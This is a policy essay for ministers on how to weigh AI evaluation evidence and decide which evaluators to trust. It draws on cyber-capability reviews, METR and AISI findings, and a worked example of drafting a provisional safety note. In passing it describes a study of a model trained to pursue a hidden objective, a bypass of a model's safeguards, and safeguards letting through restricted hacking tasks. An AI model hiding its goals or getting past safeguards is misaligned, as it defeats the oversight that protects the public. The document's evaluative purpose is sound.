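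AISI did get access. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. But as Quinn reported, AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The best public review came out on 11 June, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the two abilities that Anthropic had announced together. For exploiting known flaws, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

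Some sceptics had argued that the two models were about equally good. Epoch AI found two reasons for this view. Some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of computing credits to the search, and a much larger search would find more flaws even with last year's model. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four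 false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

Curl is a single case, and an unusually hard one, because so many people and programs had already searched it. It shows that Mythos Preview added little where others had looked carefully, but most software has not been searched that carefully.

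Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws held up, but its claim about finding them remained unproven. This matters for the export order because Amazon's researchers had mostly shown Fable 5 finding flaws, where models of its class had the least clear advantage over older ones. An adviser who had read Epoch AI's review that Thursday would have had good reason to ask on Friday for a comparison with older models.

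Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made an alarming video about the model a few days after the announcement. When critics called it exaggerated, he published a response, *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, which put the chance that the claims were overstated at 50%.

### Programmers with and without AI

METR's best-known experiment has had a more confusing history. Between February and June 2025, experienced programmers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed that AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

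METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. In February 2026 it announced that the data gave an "unreliable signal" (METR, 2026). Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Others worked on something else while their AI agents were running, so nobody could say how long a task had taken.

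Leaving out tasks in this way understates the benefit of AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours unaided. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25 of 100 hours, or 25%. If the programmer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining tasks would take 70 hours unaided, and the trial would show a saving of ten hours, or 14%.

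| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, programmers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so even apart from the missing tasks, the second trial did not establish that AI saved time. METR still thought it likely that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, partly because of what the programmers told its researchers. It called its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

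Posts soon circulated claiming that METR had now found an 18% boost, which Bowley corrected. The mistake was easy to make because the title of METR's announcement was about changing the design of its experiment, and readers who wanted a result took the most striking number in the text. METR's own summary was also firmer than the announcement. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR wrote that the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration" and that the method is now unreliable, but it left out the intervals.

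A minister who followed only the headlines would have learned in 2025 that AI slows programmers down and in 2026 that it speeds them up by 18%. The second trial does not show that the first was wrong. The first result applied to early 2025 tools, used by experienced people on projects they knew well. The 18% figure should not have replaced it. The accurate update was that the old result was probably out of date and that METR did not yet have a new one.

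### From eight months to under five

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had internally revised that estimate to 4.7 months. When it later published the new figure in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI did not know whether they marked a new, faster one.

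AISI estimated that, in its restricted test set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. If that task length doubled every eight months, it would reach about 45 minutes after a year, compared with about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Newer models account for some of the change, but probably not all of it. The 4.7-month doubling time describes progress since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The earlier report's data went back to 2023, when progress was slower. The choice of starting date alone can change the estimate. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, another group, Lyptus Research, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, and neither figure corrects the other because they cover different periods.

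In November 2025, the month of AISI's eight-month estimate, Peters (2025) described an independent analysis that gave a shorter estimate of about five months. Its evidence was weaker because it relied heavily on AI to estimate how long people would take. But an adviser who had seen both estimates could have told a minister "five to eight months", and the February figure would have been only slightly outside that range.

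AISI had warned that eight months was "an estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time might be shorter. But AISI itself left this caveat out of the report's executive summary, the part officials are most likely to read, and included it only in the body. Those who read the full text learned that progress was at least this fast and had less reason to be surprised in 2026.

AISI announced the revision well. It put the old and new figures side by side in the opening paragraphs and explained their limits. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test could no longer measure how good those models were. AISI also checked whether any single model was driving the result, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one it left out. AISI was slow to publish, however. It had the new figure in February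 but published it only after two more models had overtaken it in April, so anyone planning from the public figure in the meantime was using one AISI had already replaced.

### Errors and overtaken findings

A finding may be revised because it was wrong from the start, or because it was right about the models of its day and then went out of date. To a minister, both look like experts changing their minds. Suppose evaluators report in March that the best model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and in September that the figure is 60. The March report was correct if a new model solved the 60, but wrong if the evaluators have discovered that a broken tool held back the March model, which could have solved 60 all along.

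Evaluators can often tell why a finding changed by rerunning the original test on the original model. If the score is the same, newer models have overtaken the original, and if it changes, the first test was flawed. This requires developers to keep old models available and evaluators to keep their methods constant. Partly for this reason, AISI limits how much computing its cyber tests use, even though the limit makes new models look weaker than they are.

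| First finding | Later finding | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass of Fable 5 gives attackers dangerous new abilities | Weaker models can do the same things | Error, by those who interpreted the test |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws | The leap in exploiting is clear, but not the one in finding | One claim confirmed, one unproven |
| AI slows experienced programmers by 19% | AI probably helps them, by an unknown amount | Overtaken, and then the method stopped working |
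| Cyber task length doubles every eight months | It doubles every 4.7 months | Partly overtaken, partly a different starting date |

A finding can also become outdated when a newer version of the same model is tested. AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview used an early version, which did not complete the harder of two simulated network attacks. A later version completed it in three of ten attempts. A note that reported the first result without the version and date would have looked wrong within weeks.

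When a finding is reversed because of an error, a minister should ask what else the evaluators found with the same method, because those results may be wrong too. When newer results have overtaken a finding, the original method may still be sound, and the minister should ask how soon the new result will be out of date. A minister who mistakes an overtaken finding for an error will stop trusting good evaluators, and evaluators who attribute an error to progress in AI will go on using a faulty test.

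Evaluators can prevent much of this confusion by adding one sentence that compares the new figure with the old one. In July 2026, AISI reported that the best freely downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. It immediately added that this was narrower than the six to ten months it had measured for earlier models. Readers could see that the change came from newer models, so they had no reason to think the old measurement was a mistake.

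## When expert advice deserves trust

A minister can seldom repeat a test of an AI model, but can find out a good deal about the people who ran it. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't. She thinks this is the right aim, rather than increasing trust, which is what governments that worry about trust usually try to do. An adviser deserves trust for a particular task if they are reliably competent at it and honest about it. For example, an evaluator who is excellent at testing models for hacking skills may know little about how hospitals defend themselves against cyberattacks.

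O'Neill also separates honesty from openness. An organisation can publish thousands of pages that no outsider can assess, and it can keep a secret without misleading anyone. She regards deception as a greater threat to trust than secrecy.

### Judging experts without being one

A minister who needs an evaluator's advice usually can't judge the evaluator's methods, which makes it hard to tell whether the evaluator is competent. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman suggests that when two experts disagree, a novice can look at their arguments, whether other experts agree, their qualifications and standing, their interests and biases, and their past record.

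Arguments can mislead, because a quick and confident reply may show only that someone debates well. An expert's past record is often better evidence, because anyone can check some expert claims once enough time has passed. For example, Goldman points out that few people can calculate the date of the next eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day.

Goldman also explains that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert would agree with the first whether or not the first was right. Suppose a minister thinks a developer's safety report has a 50% chance of being sound. If a reviewer endorses 90% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones, an endorsement raises that chance to 75%. If the reviewer endorses every report, the chance stays at 50%. The minister therefore has reason to ask how often the reviewer has declined to endorse a report.

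Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic about non-experts. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) uses global warming to argue that anyone with web access can judge whom to believe. Her most useful criterion is how experts respond to criticism. Someone who avoids peer review, or keeps repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation, is a poor guide however eminent they are. Anderson also relies on qualifications and consensus, which work well for climate science. AI evaluation is too young to offer much of either, and many of the best-informed people work for the companies whose models are being tested.

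### Advisers who widen the choice

An expert can pass all these tests and still serve a minister badly. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke contrasts issue advocates, who argue for one course of action, with honest brokers, who set out several options so decision-makers can choose according to their own values. After the simulated attack on a hospital network, an advocate might tell the minister to block the model. A broker would explain the benefits and drawbacks of warning hospitals, limiting the model to trusted users, holding it for a week or blocking it.

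Pielke objects to people who present a political preference as if the science required it, which he calls stealth issue advocacy, but not to open advocacy. David Sencer came close to stealth advocacy in 1976, when he gave his superiors only a "go or no go" choice on swine flu vaccination. Some decisions don't need a broker. If a tornado is heading for a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so they need to know where it is more than they need a list of options. AI decisions are rarely like this, because people disagree about the danger and about what they would give up to avoid it.

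*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) examines why some scientific advice on the environment influences decisions and some doesn't. It concludes that, to have influence, advice has to be credible, relevant to the decision, and legitimate, meaning that the people it affects think the process was fair to them. Improving one of these can damage another. If a developer's engineers help to design a test, the result may be more accurate, but a sceptical legislator may think the company rigged it. The results of a classified test may convince only the few officials who can read them.

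### Six conditions a minister can check

These accounts suggest six questions that a minister or an adviser can ask in a short phone call.

| Condition | Question | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | What did you see, and what did you ask for and not get? | "We read the developer's summary" |
| Independence | Who can change, delay or stop your report? | "The company approves the text" |
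| Disclosed interests | Who pays you, and who might employ you next? | "We handle conflicts internally" |
| Outside review | Who checked this, and did they see the same evidence? | "Other experts read our conclusions" |
| Past record | What have you forecast, and what happened? | "We got the big things right" |
| Duty to correct | How and when will you tell me if you change your mind? | "It will be in next year's report" |

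Honesty and independence can't make up for poor access, because an expert who hasn't examined a model has no findings to report. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. One failure is weak evidence, but most outside evaluators have had the same limited access as the fourth team.

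Access and independence also conflict while developers can refuse to cooperate, because an evaluator who criticises a company harshly may not see its next model. METR's early work shows how weak an evaluator's position can be. It tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to call this work an audit.

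Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't always resolve it. In 2026 the British government agreed that Matt Clifford could keep chairing ARIA, its agency for ambitious research, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers whether any conflict is too significant to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. Clifford has since resigned from ARIA.

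Developers' safety policies do poorly on most of these conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover only written policies, and some companies may do more in practice. Companies had also weakened some commitments without clear justification, and outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a lowered standard without a log of changes.

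### Scoring past forecasts

A minister can assess an adviser's past forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

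One forecast is too little to judge an adviser's skill, so scorers average the squared errors of many forecasts, and a lower average is better. If an adviser gives an 80% chance to each of ten events and eight happen, the average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. A colleague who called all ten certain would average 0.20, and one who said 50% every time would average 0.25.

The Brier score also gives advisers a reason to be honest. If an adviser believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is:

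*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on what the adviser states, and the squared gap between *q* and *p* is zero only when *q* equals *p*. An adviser who exaggerates to get attention, or lowers a figure to avoid blame, should therefore expect a worse score.

Advisers' scores are comparable only when they have answered the same questions, since anyone can score well by forecasting near-certain events. Warnings are also hard to score because people act on them. If an adviser gives a 60% chance of an attack and hospitals fix the flaw that night, the lack of an attack is weak evidence against the forecast. The adviser should instead forecast what will happen if hospitals don't fix the flaw, and nobody should score that forecast if hospitals do fix it.

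Tracking how often experts' forecasts prove correct is still worthwhile, because fame is a poor guide to accuracy. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that those most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate.

The Brier score is least useful for rare catastrophes, the events that worry ministers most. Suppose developers release 100 models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. One adviser correctly says 1% each time, and another says 0%. There is about a 37% chance that no catastrophe happens, and then the adviser who said 0% gets a perfect score of 0. If exactly one happens, the adviser who said 1% scores only slightly better, averaging 0.0099 against 0.0100. The logarithmic score would give an infinite penalty for saying 0% if a catastrophe then happened, but ministers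 want to identify bad advisers before that.

Policymakers can judge an expert's reliability partly by asking for forecasts that they can check soon, such as whether red-teamers will find a universal jailbreak within 30 days, or whether any model will complete the last stage of the hospital attack by March. Twenty such questions a year would soon produce a useful record. The questions should concern steps towards the feared harm, because someone who forecasts test scores well may know little about criminals.

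A government could also test evaluators by giving them models with planted faults, as in the hidden-aim experiment, and counting how many they find. Another team could rerun a sample of their evaluations to see whether the results hold. Neither test measures how well an evaluator judges the chance of a catastrophe, but policymakers shouldn't rely on reassurances about real faults from an evaluator who misses half the planted ones.

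### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* meets some of these conditions well but fails one badly. Its main finding is that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but called this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

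Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to thezvi, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report's opening. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

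On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to ask Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. The request was still open on 5 December.

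Anthropic has a good safety argument for not publishing exactly what drives the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that doing so could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries the full statement. But the secrecy also protected Anthropic from competitors while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

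Byrne is right that confidential disclosure would avoid most of this harm, but each extra reader makes a leak more likely. According to METR's *Updates*, METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. Members of Parliament would also struggle with evidence that left specialists unsure.

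Two or three independent specialists could instead read the full report on secure premises and tell the committee whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR has done this kind of review for others. METR (2026) examined all five redactions in an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and judged that disclosing the passages would have had some downside for the company without significantly improving public understanding. Nobody has yet publicly done the same for METR's own report.

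METR had very good access. It saw scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff, although thezvi notes that Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive even for METR. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. AISI helps fund METR, so a minister who hears the same warning from both shouldn't treat them as wholly separate sources.

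METR's record is mixed. According to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That was a poor forecast if METR's new estimate is right. But researchers who publish a result that contradicts their own expectations are less likely to have set out to find it. METR has also rejected Anthropic's reasoning in its reviews of the company's risk reports, so it doesn't automatically agree with the company.

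The report fails on outside review. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Mythos, as thezvi acknowledges. The steady acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included, and their scores come from Anthropic's own index. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR, but the company can't independently review a report about itself. It also has conflicting interests, since fast progress attracts investors and alarms regulators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thinks the risk report that Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration.

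Outsiders will be able to check more of this as Anthropic releases the models. METR could help by publishing forecasts now of the models' scores on public tests, which anyone could then check. Until then, a minister can treat "about twice as fast, but possibly 1.3 or 3 times" as the judgement of one unusually well-placed group. That is enough to justify planning for faster progress. The 80% figure is much weaker, and no expensive decision should depend on it.

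Later reports may be easier to check. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, along with company hardware and office space. They can publish assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. McCandlish described this arrangement as separate from the acceleration report. Anthropic can still redact material such as customer data, privileged information and some details of how its models work. If it interprets "details" broadly, it could remove the evidence that Byrne wants to see. Evaluators who work in the same office as the people they assess may also adopt their assumptions.

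### AISI's access to American models

METR had seen the evidence it asked the public to take on trust, but in September 2026 AISI could not test some of the models on which British ministers might want its advice. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

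Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The story came out around the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Neither company confirmed the report to ITPro.

A senior US official gave Politico two reasons, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*: the developers are American, and the government wants to secure American systems before it lets partners see the models. The second reason is somewhat persuasive, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have fixed them. But British hospitals and banks also need time to fix those flaws. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home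 and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told Byrne's committee that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He said AISI could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But Anthropic's decision to withhold the model worried people in Whitehall and in AISI itself, according to Financial Times sources cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

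The British objection is partly about what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy, since an American review might be competent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, despite requests from prominent organisations on the left and right. A British minister would therefore have to accept the result without knowing the standard behind it. American testers also have less reason to look for weaknesses in software used mainly by British hospitals.

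The problem was only partly new and only partly Washington's doing. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving AISI early access, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. In July 2026, researchers told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

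AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, so it has since regained at least some access to Anthropic's models. McBride's prediction may still come true, because the White House can make another request.

Missing one model doesn't make AISI any less trustworthy about the models it has tested, but a minister needs to know which those are, and the government doesn't always disclose this. In January, an MP asked whether four other developers had given AISI early access to their models, as Google had with Gemini 3. The AI minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). This may help AISI keep developers' confidence, but it means outsiders can't tell whether AISI tested a model and found nothing alarming or never tested it.

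AISI has also been slow to answer Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained on 7 September that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its meeting request, and that AISI had then offered a date when members would be away. AISI could answer much of this criticism by regularly giving ministers and the committee a list of the models it asked to test but did not receive. The list would reveal nothing about how AISI runs its tests.

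## Writing a provisional finding within a day

An evaluator who meets every condition for trust can still mislead a minister with a badly written note. In an invented example, a developer plans to release Model X at noon on Thursday and has promised the government that the model's safeguards will stop at least 90% of restricted tasks, which here means hacking jobs that the model should refuse. On Tuesday, evaluators finish a first test, in which Model X completes 3 of 20 such tasks. They asked for each task once, in plain words, and did not try to trick the model. The minister's office wants a note by 4 p.m.

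### Start with the decision

The drafter should first phone the minister's office and ask which decision is pending, who will make it and by when. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French evaluation institute INESIA similarly advises that evaluators with little time should settle which decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. For Model X, the drafter learns from the call that the minister can ask for a delay until Thursday morning. A larger test will finish on Wednesday afternoon, so Tuesday's note doesn't have to settle the matter.

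The drafter also needs to know why the evaluators ran the test. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define their purpose before they start and to include it in their reports. The purpose limits what the note can claim. Twenty plain requests can't show how the safeguards would hold up against a skilled attacker. The network left the interpretation of results out of its guidance, though that is most of what a minister needs.

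### Write one sentence that keeps its qualification

The drafter next writes the finding as a single sentence and tries to cut it down, as a hurried editor would. If the sentence still works without its main qualification, it needs rewriting. The AISI directors' phrase "though remain highly uncertain" would have failed this test. For Model X, the drafter could write, "Three failures in 20 tasks are not enough to show whether the safeguards meet the 90% standard." An editor can't remove "not enough to show whether" and still have a sentence, so a headline writer who wants to drop the qualification has to write a new one.

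There is some evidence that careful wording in press releases carries through to news coverage. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence for some releases, and a separate statement about whether the study could show cause and effect for others. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested changes to the headlines and claims, and 52% when they hadn't. The gain was small, but press offices could refuse the suggestions, and many of the other releases were already careful. When releases were instead grouped by whether their final wording matched the evidence, the figures were 60% and 32%, although that comparison was not randomised.

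News stories were more likely to drop separate caveats. Even when a press release contained one, only 20% of the resulting stories did. Neither change detectably reduced news coverage, the outcome press officers usually fear.

### Give the probability, the confidence and the evidence

A rough interval takes a minute with a calculator. Add two successes and two failures to the result, so that 3 of 20 becomes 5 of 24, or 20.8%. Then go about two standard errors either way:

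0.208 ± 1.96 × √(0.208 × 0.792 / 24) ≈ 0.05 to 0.37

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 5% to 37%. The usual textbook formula, without the four extra results, gives −1% to 31%, and a failure rate can't be negative. The adjusted formula also reproduces an example from ISED, Canada's industry ministry. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, 83 correct answers out of 100 give a range of 74% to 89%.

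NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks rely on unstated assumptions and confuse different meanings of performance. Model X's interval, for example, assumes that the 20 tasks are a fair sample of similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) offers better methods that also estimate how hard each task is, but they fit better in the full report than in a note due at 4 p.m.

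Since the interval includes 10%, the test can't show whether the safeguards meet the standard, but the evaluators can still estimate a probability. If every failure rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, three failures in 20 would put the chance that the true rate is above 10% at about 85%. The evaluators lower this to 75% because the developer's own tests had looked better. The drafter gives that number in one sentence and explains in the next why confidence is low. A number also avoids words such as "likely", whose meaning varies between official scales.

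Below that, the note should separate what the evaluators saw, what they infer and what they don't know. A reader can then question an inference without doubting the record. The list of unknowns should include only those that bear on the decision. For Model X, the most important is whether attackers could get the same help from models already on sale. Officials had not publicly settled that question when they ordered Fable 5 offline. Another unknown is whether repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed. If each request had an independent 15% chance of success, ten requests would succeed at least once about 80% of the time, but if the safeguards always stop the same tasks, repeating a blocked request would not help.

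### Record dissent and what would change the judgement

As in any expert elicitation, each reviewer should give a probability before seeing a draft. Three of Model X's four reviewers say about 75%. The fourth says 40%, because two of the three completed tasks relied on the same trick.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to disclose notable disagreements about what the results mean. If there were none, they must say so. This is a good habit for urgent notes too, since a reader who finds no mention of dissent can't tell whether anybody asked about it.

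McCaslin and colleagues also ask which results would have led to a different conclusion, and whether the developer registered them in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three of the most detailed developer reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave concrete conditions for reaching a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh evidence as a whole, so they suggest publishing an indicative list of conditions that the developer can later revise. Three reports are too few to describe the industry, and practice may have changed since.

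Conditions are easier to write when the next result is a day away. The evaluators are giving Model X 80 new tasks. If it completes 13 or more, the total will be at least 16 of 100, the whole interval will lie above 10%, and they will conclude that the safeguards fall short. If it completes two or fewer, they will conclude that the safeguards probably meet the standard. If it completes three to 12, they will still be in doubt. Writing these numbers down on Tuesday prevents anyone from choosing a more convenient pass mark on Wednesday. The note should also give the hour of the next update, so the minister knows whether they can wait for it.

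### Add options, then find an outside reader

Evaluators disagree about how close they should come to recommending policy. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the think tank RAND, urges them to connect each result to a concrete risk, a threshold and a policy that officials could use. Wei is right that a minister can't act on a score alone. But if the policy options appear in the same paragraph as the finding, a minister who dislikes the options may doubt the test. The options should therefore have their own heading, and preferably a different author. Each option needs a cost estimate and the name of whoever made it, because a developer has an interest in making delay look expensive.

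Finally, someone who didn't work on the test should read the note once, then say from memory what it means and what they would do. Doctors use the same check, called teach-back, to find out whether patients have understood them. Sherman Kent learned how differently an official had read "serious possibility" only because the official happened to ask. If the reader gets the finding wrong, the drafter should rewrite the sentence that misled them rather than add a caveat lower down.

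The minister's office may also use AI to shorten the note. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. On medical articles, the odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Asking for accuracy made overgeneralization worse in five of the six models given that request. The most common error was replacing a numerical result with a general statement, as "completed 3 of 20 tasks" might become "completes restricted tasks". The last tests were in March 2025, so the figures don't describe current models. If security rules allow, a drafter can check in a minute how the office's own tool changes the note.

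### A poor note and a better one

A drafter who skipped these steps might send this:

> Testing found that Model X might help malicious actors carry out cyberattacks and that its safeguards had a 15% failure rate. These results are preliminary, so caution is warranted. Further testing is under way. Ministers may wish to consider whether the release should go ahead.

Nothing in it is false. But a minister can't tell that 15% means three tasks, what standard the developer promised to meet, or that a better result will arrive before the release. "Call for caution" could mean caution about the model or about the test. The last sentence hints at a delay without giving its cost. With the same evidence, the drafter could have written:

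> As of 4 p.m. on Tuesday, after our first test, we cannot yet tell whether Model X's safeguards meet the developer's 90% standard. There is about a 75% chance that they fall short, but our confidence in that figure is low because we have tried only 20 tasks, once each. The decision is whether to ask the developer to delay Thursday's noon release, and our next result will arrive in time, on Wednesday at 5 p.m. We asked Model X to do 20 hacking tasks that it should refuse, and it completed three. From this we infer that it would complete between 5% and 37% of similar tasks (95% interval). We do not know whether models already on sale would do as much, or whether asking repeatedly would work more often. One of our four reviewers puts the chance that the safeguards fall short at 40%, because two of the three completed tasks relied on the same trick. We are now running 80 new tasks, and will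 conclude that the safeguards fall short if Model X completes 13 or more, or that they probably meet the standard if it completes two or fewer. Four people worked on this for six hours, and nobody has yet read the full logs. The developer gave us access but has not seen this note. The policy team has identified three options: (1) waiting for Wednesday's result, which costs nothing and leaves 19 hours before the release; (2) asking the developer today to prepare for a delay, which would take some staff time; or (3) asking for a delay now, which the developer says would cost £2 million a day and which would prove unnecessary if the safeguards pass.

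### The update

By Wednesday afternoon Model X has completed 17 of the 80 new tasks. The total is 20 of 100, and the same formula gives an interval of 13% to 29%.

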